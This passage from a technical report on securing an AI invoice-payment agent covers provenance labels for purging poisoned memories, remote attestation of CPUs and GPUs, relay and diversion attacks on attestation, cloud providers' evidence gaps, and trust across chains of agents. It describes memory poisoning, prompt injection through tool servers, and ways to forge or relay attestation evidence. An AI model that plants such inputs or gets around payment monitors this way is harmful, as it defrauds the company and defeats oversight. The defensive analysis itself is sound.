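Once the company discovers that the April 7 email was fraudulent, it has to remove the email's effects. The agent has since stored a summary of the email and a record of a successful payment to 4471. If each entry lists its sources, the software can find everything derived from the email and remove it in one operation.

Motwani tested this by withdrawing every document that had contained a planted item. Without labels, 67% to 93% of the saved items remained, depending on the model, because the agent's notes didn't include their source document. With labels, none remained. The software can keep a record of the removal for investigators. *MemLineage* adds a signed deletion marker to its hash-based log instead of erasing the old entry.

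Motwani didn't measure how much genuine information was removed along with the planted items. The labels covered whole sessions, so if the agent read the fraudulent email and a genuine delivery notice in the same session, withdrawing the email would also remove what the agent learned from the notice. *MemSecBench* (2026) traces poisoned memories from storage to their consequences and then tests selective repair. According to Motwani, it found that this kind of loss is common. More precise links would preserve more of the genuine notes, but some of the poisoned content would remain if the software underestimated the email's influence on a later summary.

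If a clerk approved account 4471, Motwani's software would have stored it again as the user's own statement. The company should keep the link from that statement to the original email. Otherwise, a search for the email's effects may miss the record that the agent trusts most.

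## How remote attestation works and what it leaves unmeasured

The software that labels the agent's memories and blocks doubtful payments runs on a virtual machine in cloud A. If cloud A's operator altered that software to skip the check, the ledger would still receive the same name and valid certificate. Remote attestation lets the company detect the change before it gives the machine anything valuable.

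### One attestation of the agent's machine

The IETF's remote attestation framework, RATS (Remote Attestation Procedures), has three main roles. The attester produces evidence, the verifier judges it, and the relying party acts on the judgement. In this example, the attester is the invoice agent's confidential VM, which runs on an AMD processor with SEV-SNP. The relying party, a key server in the company's own data centre, holds the key to the agent's encrypted memory. The verifier is a program the company runs alongside that server.

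1. Cloud A starts the VM. The processor hashes the memory pages that contain the VM's software, along with data about each page. The resulting measurement is the launch digest.
2. The agent program asks for the memory key, and the key server replies with a nonce.
3. The agent program generates a key pair, hashes the nonce together with the public key, and hands the result to a small security processor inside the AMD chip.
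4. The security processor writes a report containing the launch digest and that hash. It signs the report with an attestation key, which it derives from a secret in the chip and the versions of its firmware.
5. The verifier checks the signature, then follows the chain of certificates from the attestation key to AMD's root key.
6. The verifier compares the contents of the report with its reference values.
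7. If everything matches, the key server encrypts the memory key with the VM's public key and sends it.

The details of the AMD chip come from Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), which describes the system behind some of WhatsApp's AI features. The main fields of the report are these:

| Field | Contents | What the verifier checks |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | The launch digest | It matches the digest of the approved software |
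| Report data | 64 bytes chosen by the software in the VM | They match the hash of this nonce and this public key |
| Policy | Settings, such as whether the operator may debug the VM | Debugging is off |
| Firmware version | The chip's security patch level | It is recent enough and agrees with AMD's certificate |
| Chip identifier | A number for this processor | It is on the company's list, if the company keeps one |
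| Signature | Made with the attestation key | It is valid, and AMD hasn't revoked the certificate |

A single missing check can defeat remote attestation. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) gives two examples from the firm's pre-launch audit of Meta's system. Users' phones accepted the patch level that the firmware reported about itself, so an attacker with old, vulnerable firmware could claim to be up to date. The attestation report also contained no nonce, so someone who broke into one VM once could have copied its report and connection keys and used them on a fake server indefinitely. Meta fixed both problems.

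The company has to supply the nonce. Sardar (2026) points out in *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS* that a machine that picks its own nonce can prepare evidence while its software is still intact and present it later.

The company also needs a trustworthy reference value. If it builds the VM's software itself, it can calculate the digest. If a vendor supplies the software, the company has to trust the vendor's digest or rebuild the software from source and get the same one. Trail of Bits says such a rebuild was still difficult for Meta's system. Meta has phones compare each measurement with a public log at Cloudflare, so that it can't secretly serve one user different software.

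### Adding the GPU

Attesting the language model in cloud B requires evidence from two chips, the CPU and the GPU. Suppose the model runs on an Nvidia H200 GPU attached to a confidential VM with Intel's TDX, the combination that Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) built and measured in *ENCLAVEX*.

CPU attestation works much as it does on AMD, but Intel adds a step. Its TDX software produces a report that only the same machine can check. A separate protected program, the quoting enclave, checks the report and then signs a version that outsiders can verify.

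To attest the GPU, software inside the VM sends it a nonce. The GPU returns measurements of its firmware and configuration, signed with a key that it generated at boot. A permanent identity key in the chip has signed that boot key, and certificates link the identity key to Nvidia. The verifier asks Nvidia whether it has revoked any of these certificates, downloads the expected measurements for that driver and firmware, and compares them with those the GPU returned.

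The company needs valid reports from both the CPU and the GPU, and the two must come from the same machine. If it checked only the CPU, it would know that the expected software was running in a protected VM, but cloud B could have attached a GPU with its protection switched off and read the invoices there. The GPU report alone would confirm that a genuine Nvidia chip was running in protected mode, but a VM that copied every prompt to cloud B's staff could obtain the same report.

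Nvidia's driver links the VM to the GPU by agreeing on encryption keys through a protocol called SPDM, and all later traffic between them is encrypted. Meta builds the GPU check into the VM's start-up software, which shuts the VM down if the check fails. Because the launch digest covers that software, a CPU report that the phone accepts also implies that the GPU passed. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) instead includes the GPU's evidence in the data that the CPU signs, so the verifier can examine it directly.

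Either design leaves some data exposed. According to Meta, the GPU's own memory isn't encrypted, and when a model runs on several GPUs of the H100's generation, the links between them aren't encrypted either. Reading the data in either place would be difficult, because it would take physical access and special equipment.

#### What EnclaveX adds and costs

Many companies use Kubernetes to manage programs across their machines. Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator can open a command line inside a confidential VM and act as its most powerful user. The launch digest stays the same, so attestation still succeeds.

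EnclaveX therefore attests the application separately. A module in the VM's operating system hashes the application when it starts and signs the result. A key service running in its own protected environment checks the VM, the GPU and then the application before sending the application its decryption keys. The operating system also blocks the tools that would let an administrator copy the application's memory. EnclaveX doesn't encrypt that memory separately from the rest of the VM, so the protection depends on those blocks.

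In tests with an 8-billion-parameter model, these additions had no measurable effect on the model's speed, but running it in a confidential VM slowed it down. Schambach and colleagues report an overhead of 35% to 63% in throughput and 35% to 74% in the time between tokens. The two ranges are consistent only if the first means that the unprotected machine produced 35% to 63% more tokens per second, which would make the protected one about 26% to 39% slower. The slowdown was largest when the model handled one request at a time, because the VM and the GPU must encrypt and copy everything they exchange, but it hardly matters for an agent that pays invoices.

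In the test, a full attestation took 1.18 seconds, of which the application's part was 0.015 seconds. Attestation in production would probably take longer. The test ran the verifier on the same machine and, because the hardware was a pre-production model, skipped the final check against Intel's root key. It also skipped GPU measurements that the verifier didn't recognise.

### Is the evidence from the machine at the other end?

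When the invoice agent connects to cloud B, valid evidence shows that a genuine VM with the right software exists somewhere. The agent must still check that its connection ends inside that VM. Suppose the evidence includes the agent's nonce but nothing else about the connection, and an attacker has redirected the agent's traffic to their own server.

1. The agent connects to the attacker's server and sends a nonce.
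2. The attacker connects to the genuine VM and passes on the nonce.
3. The VM returns valid evidence containing the nonce, and the attacker forwards it to the agent.
4. The agent checks the signature, the measurement and the nonce, and finds nothing wrong.
5. The agent sends the invoice and its notes, encrypted for the attacker's server. The attacker reads them, forwards them to the VM and returns the model's reply.

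This is a relay attack. The agent gets a sensible answer, so nobody notices, and the attacker can replace the account number in the reply on its way back.

In a diversion attack, an attacker who has the attestation key of any genuine machine, anywhere in the world, redirects the agent to a machine that uses that key to sign false evidence. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) reports this weakness in Intel's RA-TLS and a draft internet standard. Both send attestation evidence in place of the server's usual certificate, so the client learns what software the server runs but not whose server it is.

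An obvious improvement is to put the server's public key in the report data as well. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes binding the evidence to the server's certificate as robust. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*. They used ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on protocols, to analyse seven ways of binding evidence during the TLS handshake, which sets up a connection. They found a relay attack on every one, including combinations of nonces and public keys.

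Their model lets the attacker learn the private key with which the VM authenticates the connection. That is a big assumption, but such a key can leak without a break-in, for example if someone clones the VM or if its random numbers are predictable. On some AMD processors, a faulty instruction for generating random numbers could return poor ones and still report success. The hardware can't detect any of this because it signs the report data without interpreting it. An attacker with the leaked key can set up a new connection, and the old evidence still applies because it is tied to the key, not the connection.

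The flaw, CVE-2026-33697, has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, the same as Heartbleed, a 2014 bug that exposed data on many web servers. It is hard to fix piecemeal, as Meta's case illustrates. After the audit, Meta added a nonce from the client's side of the TLS connection, which stops replays but is one of the seven bindings that failed. Meta's updated specification combines a nonce with the server's public key, which is another of the seven. In September 2026, Sardar and colleagues still listed Meta's system and Edgeless Systems' Contrast as vulnerable.

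Sardar recommends attesting just after the handshake. By then, both ends share a secret, and the VM can put a value derived from it in the report. A relay involves two connections with different secrets, so the values don't match. As of April, Sardar knew of no attacks on this method, though a formal proof was still in progress.

#### Session attestation

Changing the TLS software of an existing service is a lot of work. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) presents TLSLatch, which ties attestation evidence to the current connection without changing the application, its certificates or its TLS library.

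It uses a number that TLS already sends. In a full TLS 1.3 handshake, the client chooses a secret x and sends g<sup>x</sup>, and the server chooses a secret y and sends Y = g<sup>y</sup>. Both can then compute g<sup>xy</sup>, from which they derive the encryption keys, but an eavesdropper can't. A program in the VM watches for the Y that the VM sends and puts this value in the report data:

b = H(server role, type of key exchange, Y)

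The client calculates b from the Y it received. If an attacker substitutes their own Y, the check fails because the VM never attested it. If the attacker passes on the genuine Y, the check succeeds, but the attacker can't read the traffic because they don't know y. A second program, on the client's machine, holds back the invoice until the check is complete. A stolen certificate key is therefore no longer enough for a relay.

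Sardar and colleagues argue that a binding needs a shared secret to prevent relays, but Y is public. In their handwritten proof, Gu and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the VM attests only values it generated itself and that y never leaves the VM. Both assumptions are reasonable, but they depend on the VM's operating system and TLS library behaving correctly.

TLSLatch added 3 to 6 milliseconds to a small request. Because the processor took 3.4 milliseconds to produce each report, the server could handle only about 270 new connections per second, down from roughly 3,100 without attestation. A batch mode recovered most of the speed by checking many connections together. But the oldest connection in a batch waited an average of more than four seconds for confirmation, and by then the invoice would already have gone out.

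The method doesn't cover shortened handshakes that resume an earlier session, and it checks each connection only once. It also fails if the attacker controls a machine that the client's policy accepts, or can forge attestation reports. In September 2026, *Mior* (XCA, 2026) showed how a malicious hypervisor could forge reports for AMD's SEV-SNP, and *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) showed how to forge them for Intel's TDX using a small device attached to the memory.

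### What the launch digest doesn't cover

Even at start-up, a VM may load code or data that the processor hasn't measured. Trail of Bits found that Meta's system read some settings after the measurement, so an insider could have used a setting to load a malicious library. The tables that describe the machine's hardware to the operating system were also unmeasured. A malicious hypervisor could have listed a fake device in them and given it access to protected memory. In both cases, the attestation would still have succeeded. Meta now restricts the settings and checks the tables as the VM starts.

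For an agent, these gaps are small compared with everything that arrives later:

| What can change a payment | Why the launch digest may not show it |
|---|---|
| System prompt | The agent may load it from a settings file after launch |
| Invoices and emails | They arrive after launch |
| Retrieved memory | It comes from a database outside the VM |
| Tool results | Other machines produce them, such as the one that runs the matching agent |
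| Updates, administrators' commands and break-ins | They change the running software, but the digest describes how it started |
| Mistakes in the approved software | The digest is the same whether or not anyone has noticed them |

If the company builds the system prompt and the list of tools into the VM's software, any edit to them changes the digest. It can also have measured software hash other files before loading them, as EnclaveX does with the application. Repeating the attestation every hour would catch a VM that had restarted with different software, but not one that an attacker had broken into while it was running, because the break-in would not change the launch digest.

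Mistakes in approved software are harder to detect, because a digest identifies a program without describing what it does. Forough and colleagues note that attestation evidence is useful only to the extent that the relying party can interpret it. Someone at the company must have read the code or trust someone who has.

#### An attested machine on May 12

Suppose the company had set all of this up before the fraud but had no rules about untrusted memories. On May 12, the agent's VM presents a valid report, and the key server releases the memory key. The agent decrypts its notes, which include the false account number. After checking both the CPU and the GPU, it sends the invoice and notes to cloud B over a properly bound connection. The genuine model proposes paying that account, the unaltered agent program signs the request, and the ledger sends $40,000 to the thief.

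The reports in this sequence are all accurate. They would let the staff stop looking for an altered agent program or an intercepted connection, which would save time in an investigation but wouldn't recover the money. More generally, Sardar and colleagues advise organisations not to treat successful attestation as proof that an agent remains under effective control.

Attestation would have been more useful if the approved software had included a monitor that blocks payments to accounts supported only by an outside email. The ledger could then have required evidence that that machine had started with the monitor in its software. Cloud A's operator couldn't have removed the monitor from the VM's software without changing the digest.

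### Attesting models and data

An ordinary attestation identifies software, but a company may care more about which model wrote a reply or what data that model was trained on. Property attestation addresses these questions by having measured software record what it did. In PAL\*M, a program inside a confidential VM carries out an operation, hashes the inputs and outputs, and puts those hashes into the report that the processor signs.

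The report for a single reply covers hashes of the prompt, the model, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and the reply, plus the GPU's evidence. The statistical tests of hosted models couldn't provide such evidence about a single reply. If cloud B offered these reports, the company could compare the hashes with its own copies of the prompt and reply, and with the published hash of the advertised model, to learn which model proposed the $40,000 payment.

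Chantasantitam and colleagues measured how much time proofs add on an H100 running Llama-3.1-8B. A test of single replies took 43 seconds with proofs and 14.5 without, mainly because the software had to hash 15 GB of model weights. When one proof covered a conversation of 50 prompts, the total rose from 227 seconds to 256, or about 13%. For an agent that makes hundreds of calls a day, the added time seems acceptable with one proof per session.

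#### Hashing a dataset in random order

Proving what data went into training is harder, because large datasets stay on an ordinary disk, outside the protected VM. The cloud operator could change a record after the software had hashed the dataset but before it used that record. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record as the training program reads it. But training programs usually read records in random order, and a hash chain would give a different result for each order. PAL\*M multiplies the hashes together instead:

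M = h(d<sub>1</sub>, 1) × h(d<sub>2</sub>, 2) × … × h(d<sub>n</sub>, n)

Here d<sub>i</sub> is record number i, and the multiplication uses the remainder after division by a 2,048-bit prime. The order of multiplication doesn't affect the result. Including the record's number prevents the operator from handing over record 7 when the program asks for record 3, a swap that could bias the training without adding or removing any data.

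This added 5.6% to the time needed to train GPT-2, a small model, and at most 2.3% to the time needed to fine-tune larger ones. Preparing a dataset took up to 60% longer because that step involves little other work, but the owner has to do it only once. Proofs can also be linked. For example, one can show that a company fine-tuned a model on a particular dataset, and another that the same model wrote a particular reply.

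#### What these proofs assume

The verifier needs someone it trusts to say what each hash stands for. If nobody credible has published the hash of the advertised model, the hash in cloud B's report can show that two replies came from the same weights, but not that those weights are the advertised model's. The verifier also has to trust the program that takes the measurements, and Intel's and Nvidia's hardware.

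Chantasantitam and colleagues checked their protocol with Tamarin, another tool that searches for attacks. They modeled the VM and its GPU as a single trusted unit, so the check doesn't cover what happens if somebody reassigns the GPU. It also leaves out physical attacks and side channels such as timing, from which an attacker can infer secrets.

The proven properties can be less informative than they sound. PAL\*M can prove that a model achieved a certain score on a public benchmark, but that score may be a poor guide to how the model handles a forged invoice. Proof of which data a model was trained on doesn't show that the data was free of planted examples. A proof for the May 12 reply would have confirmed exactly what the model read, including the false account number, but would not have shown that the number was false.

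## Attestation across clouds and on-premises machines

The invoice agent's attestation reports come from an AMD machine in cloud A, an Intel machine with an Nvidia GPU in cloud B, and a server in the company's own data centre. Even if all the reports pass their checks, they cover different amounts of software and depend on different organisations.

On a public cloud, the launch digest usually covers much less of the software in the agent's VM than the examples so far have assumed. They assumed that it covers everything, including the monitor that blocks doubtful payments. *SoK* (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues, 2025), which compares confidential VMs on the three largest clouds, points out that AMD's digest typically includes only the virtual firmware, a small program that starts the operating system. The operating system, the agent program and the monitor load later, from a disk. If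 cloud A's operator altered the monitor on that disk, the digest could stay the same, and the key server would still hand over the memory key.

Measured direct boot closes this gap by putting hashes of the kernel (the core of the operating system) and its start-up files into the firmware before the processor measures the firmware. But this requires suitable firmware, and in early 2025 none of the three clouds let customers supply their own.

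### Four kinds of hardware evidence

| Technology | Who signs | What the evidence measures | What identifies the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel TDX | Intel's quoting enclave, under a certificate from Intel | The firmware at launch, then the rest of the start-up in four further registers | A platform number that Intel assigns |
| AMD SEV-SNP | AMD's security processor, with a key for one chip (VCEK) or for one cloud provider (VLEK) | The VM's initial memory, usually just the firmware | The chip's number with a VCEK, only the provider's with a VLEK |
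| Arm CCA | The platform's key for the chip and its firmware, and a second key for the VM | The VM's initial contents, plus registers for later software | An identifier linked to the platform's key |
| AWS Nitro | Amazon's own hypervisor | The start-up code and the customer's disk image | Amazon's own identifiers, which no outside chip maker certifies |

According to AWS's *Attest an Amazon EC2 instance with AMD SEV-SNP*, customers who rent a whole physical server get reports signed with AMD's VCEK, and customers who share a server get reports signed with its VLEK. A VLEK report shows that the machine belongs to a particular provider's fleet but not which machine it is, so a company that shares a server can't use the report to check the machine against a list of approved chips.

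Arm licenses its designs to other companies, so a verifier needs certificates from whichever company made the chip. Forough and colleagues describe the ecosystem for Arm's CCA as newer than Intel's and AMD's, and say most of its uses for agents are still research prototypes.

Amazon designs Nitro's hardware, writes its hypervisor and runs the cloud. Confidential computing is supposed to protect customers from the cloud provider, so Eisoldt and colleagues leave Nitro's evidence out of their comparison.

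### What the cloud providers add

**Azure** runs Microsoft software called a paravisor inside the customer's VM. The paravisor has more privileges than the customer's operating system and contains a virtual TPM, or vTPM, which imitates a security chip in software. Microsoft describes two pieces of evidence. AMD's or Intel's hardware signs a report that covers the paravisor, the firmware and a hash of data that includes the vTPM's public key. The vTPM then signs a record of how the operating system started.

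The verifier has to check the signatures on the hardware report and the vTPM record, as well as the hash that connects the two. Without the hash check, an attacker could pair a genuine hardware report with a vTPM record from a different machine. Docs.rs' *Crate az_tdx_vtpm*, the documentation for a library that collects this evidence, leaves the hash check to the verification software.

The paravisor produces the record of the operating system, so the record is only as reliable as the paravisor. Eisoldt and colleagues couldn't verify Azure's paravisor because its source was closed. Microsoft has since published the source of a newer one, OpenHCL. Phoronix's *Microsoft Open-Sources Rust-Written OpenHCL For Running Confidential Intel/AMD VMs* says OpenHCL was already running on Azure, but Eisoldt and colleagues say the confidential VMs they studied didn't use it. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) treats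 the closed version as a past problem. Customers can check whether their own VMs use OpenHCL by building it from source and comparing the result with the measurement in the hardware report.

The paravisor also makes attestation reports harder to read. Slides from a 2026 talk at FOSDEM, an open-source conference, list the operating system's privilege level on Azure as 0, followed by "True result 2?". Red Hat explains that the paravisor runs at level 0 and the operating system at level 2. Microsoft also lets customers run a fully adapted operating system without a paravisor.

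**Google Cloud** sells three types of "Confidential VM", which provide very different evidence. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* explains that on the oldest type, AMD SEV, the chip only encrypts memory, and all the evidence comes from a vTPM that Google manages. On AMD SEV-SNP, the chip measures the firmware, and Google's vTPM records everything after that. On Intel TDX, all the measurements are in Intel's registers, so Google's hypervisor can't alter them.

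But Google writes the firmware, and on TDX that firmware determines what gets recorded about the software that loads after it. Customers can download the firmware file and compare its hash with the chip's measurement. Eisoldt and colleagues couldn't rebuild the file from source, so they still count Google among the parties a customer has to trust.

**AWS** offers two kinds of evidence, and each leaves something different unverified. Its SEV-SNP machines use open-source firmware, so customers can reproduce AMD's measurement without relying on Amazon. But that measurement doesn't cover the operating system. In early 2025, Amazon's tools also modified each image before launch in a way customers couldn't inspect.

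AWS introduced the other kind, instance attestation, in September 2025 (AWS, 2025). The customer builds a disk image, and the build process calculates a hash of everything in it. A vTPM called NitroTPM measures the machine as it starts, and the hypervisor signs the result. This covers the operating system and the agent program, but Amazon supplies the signature. According to AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents*, the registers for the earliest start-up code hold constant values so that Amazon can update that code safely. The customer therefore cannot see when that code changes.

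#### Which links a customer can check

Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)*, use four attestation levels. AL1 covers the chip, AL2 the firmware, AL3 the kernel and AL4 all the other software. Here are the four levels applied to the providers' evidence:

| Level | Azure | Google Cloud, TDX | AWS, SEV-SNP | AWS, NitroTPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, chip | AMD or Intel signs | Intel signs | AMD signs | Amazon signs |
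| AL2, firmware | The chip measures Microsoft's paravisor and firmware | The chip measures Google's firmware, and Google signs the expected value | The chip measures it, and the customer can reproduce the value | Constant values, so the customer relies on Amazon |
| AL3, kernel | Microsoft's vTPM records it | Google's firmware records it in Intel's registers | No evidence | The customer calculates the expected value, and Amazon signs the measurement |
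| AL4, other software | Only what the customer's software adds to the vTPM | Only what the customer's software adds to a register | No evidence | Covered by the same image hash |

In this table, evidence about the agent program always depends on the cloud provider's software. Thijsman and colleagues note that basic attestation focuses on AL1 and AL2, and that customers can often see little or nothing of the code that runs inside the VM.

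How much this matters depends on the adversary. NitroTPM would detect the change if an employee of the company removed the payment monitor from the agent's image, but it doesn't protect against Amazon. AMD's report limits what the cloud operator can do to the VM's memory, but it wouldn't reveal the employee's change. Eisoldt and colleagues call the offerings they studied superfluous, strictly speaking, because none of them removes the need to trust the provider. That seems too strong, because a technician with access to one server probably can't also change the provider's firmware and its published measurements, so the hardware still protects against some insiders.

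Some of their specific complaints may also be out of date. They found that Azure cached the hardware report and gave customers no way to add a nonce. Microsoft's current design has a 64-byte field for the customer's own data, and the hardware report includes a hash of that field.

### Choosing a verifier

The company also has to decide who checks this evidence. Google Cloud describes two arrangements from the RATS framework. In the passport model, the agent's VM sends its evidence to a verifier, gets a signed result and forwards it to the ledger. In the background-check model, the VM sends its evidence to the ledger, which passes it to a verifier. The background-check model suits payments better, because the ledger's owner chooses the verifier and the evidence.

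| Verifier | Whom the company trusts, besides the hardware's maker | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's service | The provider | The organisation that runs the machine also judges it |
| Intel Trust Authority | Intel | On Azure, the evidence still depends on Microsoft's paravisor |
| The company's own verifier | Its staff and the authors of its software | It must support every format and keep up with changes |
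| TrustMee | The verifier's operator, and whoever wrote the checking code for each platform | The company may approve faulty checking code |

A cloud provider's own verifier is the easiest to set up. Microsoft's verifier runs in its own protected environment and sends evidence about itself, but Eisoldt and colleagues could check that evidence only against a value from Microsoft. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* says Google's verifier works only with AMD SEV machines, but another page of Google's documentation says it also supports Intel TDX. Amazon's key management service can check NitroTPM evidence itself, but AWS tells customers to build their own checks if they want to prove something to an outside service, and the company's ledger would be an outside service.

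Intel Trust Authority is separate from the cloud providers and can check evidence from an Intel processor and an Nvidia GPU together, which suits the hosted model in cloud B. However, it still relies on Microsoft's paravisor when it checks an Azure vTPM. It uses a key that the paravisor created, and requires TDX evidence to verify that key. If the paravisor recorded the wrong kernel, Intel would accept the record.

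*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes how Manifold Labs uses Intel's service on a platform that rents out machines owned by anonymous strangers. Each VM's disk is encrypted, and a key server releases the disk key only after Intel has accepted the evidence. The platform also spreads the checking among several validators so that no single party can manipulate the results. But the validators can't access Intel's service directly and must go through Manifold's key server, so customers still depend on Manifold for the result.

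#### Evidence that comes with its own checking code

A company that runs its own verifier avoids these intermediaries but has to run a lot of platform-specific code. Trustee, an open-source verifier, treats Intel and AMD machines as two platforms and the same chips behind Azure's vTPM as two more. In *TrustMee*, Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) warn that the code for each platform has to parse data that an attacker may have written. A bug in one platform's code could let the attacker take over the verifier and approve fake evidence for every platform.

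TrustMee moves the platform-specific code out of the verifier:

1. The machine sends its evidence and identifies a small program that can check it. The program is in WebAssembly, a portable format that runs in a sandbox.
2. The verifier hashes the program and runs it in the sandbox, away from the key that signs results.
3. The program checks the hardware's signature and certificates, and extracts the measurements.
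4. The verifier compares the measurements with its reference values and signs a result, which includes the program's hash and the public key of its author, if the author signed it.
5. The relying party checks that it has approved this program or this author.

The last step is necessary because the suspect machine chooses the program that checks it, and an attacker could otherwise send one that approves everything. Even with that step, the company has to trust whoever wrote the approved program for AMD's evidence, but a bug in that program shouldn't affect the results for Intel's. In tests, TrustMee checked Intel's evidence as fast as Trustee once it was running, and added less than 3 milliseconds for AMD's when the host did the cryptography.

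One of these programs also reads the policy that controls a set of containers (packaged applications) and lists the images and commands the policy allows. Trustee shows only a hash of the policy. A similar program could perhaps list the tools an agent may use, which would put much more information in the ledger than a hash does.

#### Common formats

Several formats let verifiers and relying parties exchange this information without separate software for each pair. The Entity Attestation Token (EAT) is a standard format for claims about a machine. The EAT Attestation Result (EAR) adds the verifier's judgement, with standardised ratings of how trustworthy the machine is. The Conceptual Messages Wrapper (CMW) can carry evidence together with reference values and certificates.

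But two results in the same format can mean different things. An EAR for a NitroTPM machine and one for an AMD machine might both report approved software, even though Amazon signed the first measurement and AMD the second. Before using the rating, the ledger should therefore check that its policy accepts the signer and verifier, and that the evidence covers the levels the policy requires.

### Reference values after an update

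The chips and vTPMs that record a start-up in stages keep the latest value of a hash chain in a register, and that value changes if the software or its loading order changes. Google Cloud warns that this makes many registers awkward to use in a policy, and recommends stable ones such as register 0 of the vTPM. However, register 0 is stable on Google's machines because it covers only a version name, the type of confidential computing and a separator, and not the firmware's code. Google Cloud's *Verify a Confidential VM instance's firmware* confirms that Google upgrades the firmware when a VM resets and that register 0 doesn't change. A company that checked only this register would miss a firmware change.

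The chip's own launch measurement changes with the firmware. Google publishes a signed list of expected measurements for each firmware version to help customers recognise a legitimate new value. On AMD machines the value also depends on the number of virtual processors, and on Intel machines it can depend on the amount of memory. So if an administrator adds two virtual processors to the agent's VM, the VM may no longer be able to get its memory key.

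Suppose Google's firmware changes overnight and the agent's VM restarts. The company can set its key server to reject the new measurement until an employee approves it, but then the agent can't pay suppliers until someone arrives at work. Or the company can accept any measurement that Google has signed, above a minimum version number. The second policy is more practical, but it lets Google decide which firmware may handle the company's data. Under either policy, the company should stop accepting old measurements so that an attacker can't start the VM with old firmware that has a known flaw.

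AWS customers face the same choice with their own images. They can approve the exact hash of each image, or approve a certificate and sign every new image with it. With a certificate, they don't have to change the policy for each update, but old images signed with it still pass. If the company added the payment monitor in June, someone could start the May version, which has no monitor, and still get the memory key. AWS's solution is to issue a new certificate whenever an old image becomes untrusted.

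AMD's security processor has its own firmware, which the cloud operator can update at any time. An update changes the signing key, so the verifier must fetch a new certificate even though nothing inside the VM has changed.

Attestation can also fail without an attack. Google documents a known fault in which an Nvidia GPU reports a mismatched measurement, and advises customers to stop the VM completely and start it again. Staff who see a few such failures may be tempted to switch off the check.

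On its own servers, the company can avoid most of this. It chooses the firmware, so it can do what Manifold does and calculate the expected measurement when it builds each image. The company still depends on Intel's or AMD's keys, and the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF, 2025) describes that dependence as a problem for large enterprises that want to control their own root of trust. A separate TPM with a certificate from the company would reduce the dependence, though the memory protection would still come from the processor's maker.

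### Evidence for the invoice agent

The table assumes that cloud A provides AMD attestation reports with a vTPM for software loaded later, as Google does, and that cloud B shares its evidence. Many providers of hosted models give their customers no such evidence.

| Component | Evidence available | Signer | Source of reference values | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's VM, cloud A | SEV-SNP report and a vTPM record of the start-up | AMD's chip for the firmware, cloud A's vTPM for the rest | Cloud A for the firmware, the company for its own image | Cloud A could falsify the record of the agent program |
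| Hosted model, cloud B | TDX quote and GPU report | Intel's quoting enclave and Nvidia's GPU | Intel, Nvidia and cloud B | Nothing links a reply to particular model weights |
| Managed database, cloud A | Merkle proofs for records, but nothing about the software | The agent signs the root | The latest root, which the ledger keeps | The database can leave notes out of a search |
| Ledger, own data centre | TDX or SEV-SNP report, perhaps with a TPM | The chip's maker, and the TPM if there is one | The company | A genuine chip could be in anyone's building |

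The gap in the database row is common. Forough and colleagues find that no deployed confidential-computing framework protects the long-term stores that agents search by meaning. Closing the gap in the last row requires separate proof of who runs the machine.

The company can't combine these rows to claim that the whole payment system is verified. If cloud B provides no evidence, for example, the company can't claim that the advertised model proposed the $40,000 payment, however good the evidence about the other parts is.

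An unverified component does less harm when a verified one checks its output. The database provides no evidence about its software, but the agent can use a Merkle proof to detect an altered account number. The agent cannot check the model's reasoning this way, but it could refuse to pay any account that two trusted sources don't confirm, whichever model proposed the payment. If the company has good evidence for the software that enforces this rule, it could then make the narrower claim that no payment was made without two sources for the account. In this example, that software runs in cloud A, and the evidence comes from cloud A's vTPM. The company would do better to run the check at the ledger, where it controls the firmware and the reference values.

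### Chains of agents

The matching agent runs on another machine, so if it reports that the packaging arrived, the ledger may also need evidence about that agent's VM. Forough and colleagues call this compound attestation and consider it an open problem. Existing frameworks let one party check one machine, and no hardware can combine the results along a chain.

One of the ledger's two ways to deal with the matching agent is to request that agent's evidence and check it directly. This relies on the fewest parties, but the ledger needs code and reference values to check every machine in the chain, including machines at other organisations, which may not want to reveal their software.

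Alternatively, the ledger can rely on the invoice agent to check the matching agent. Suppose the invoice agent's program accepts reports only from machines with approved measurements. If the ledger has verified that the invoice agent is running a program with this rule, it can infer that the matching agent passed. The inference fails if the approved list comes from a settings file that the measurement doesn't cover, or if the matching agent may hand the work to a third agent without checking it. Forough and colleagues similarly conclude that whether trust can pass along a chain depends on what each claim means, how the agents delegate, and whether an intermediary has authority to vouch for others.

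Some systems solve parts of the problem. In Omega, the agent platform from *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, messages between agents include a commitment to each agent's full software configuration, so the recipient can check the configuration before cooperating. BlockA2A provides a shared log of what each agent did and a way to revoke its permissions. According to Forough and colleagues, nobody has yet proposed a complete method that also covers freshness, revocation and the limits of each agent's authority.

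Tools are often the weakest part of a chain. Forough and colleagues cite an analysis of the Model Context Protocol which found that any tool server can claim any permissions. In 847 attack scenarios, the protocol's design raised the success rate of prompt injection by 23% to 41% compared with other ways of connecting tools. The analysis also proposed AttestMCP, which makes servers prove their capabilities and authenticates their messages.

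#### Freshness at each step

A nonce from the ledger shows that the invoice agent's evidence is recent, but the invoice agent may have checked the matching agent much earlier. Manifold's machines repeat their attestation about every 72 minutes. If each agent in the chain followed that schedule, the ledger could rely on a 72-minute-old report from the invoice agent, which was itself based on a 72-minute-old report from the matching agent. The ledger's information about the matching agent could then be up to 144 minutes old. With n steps, the delay can reach 72n minutes.

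The ledger can prevent this by having the agents pass its nonce down the chain. If the ledger sends n<sub>1</sub>, the invoice agent computes

n<sub>2</sub> = H(n<sub>1</sub>, invoice agent's public key)

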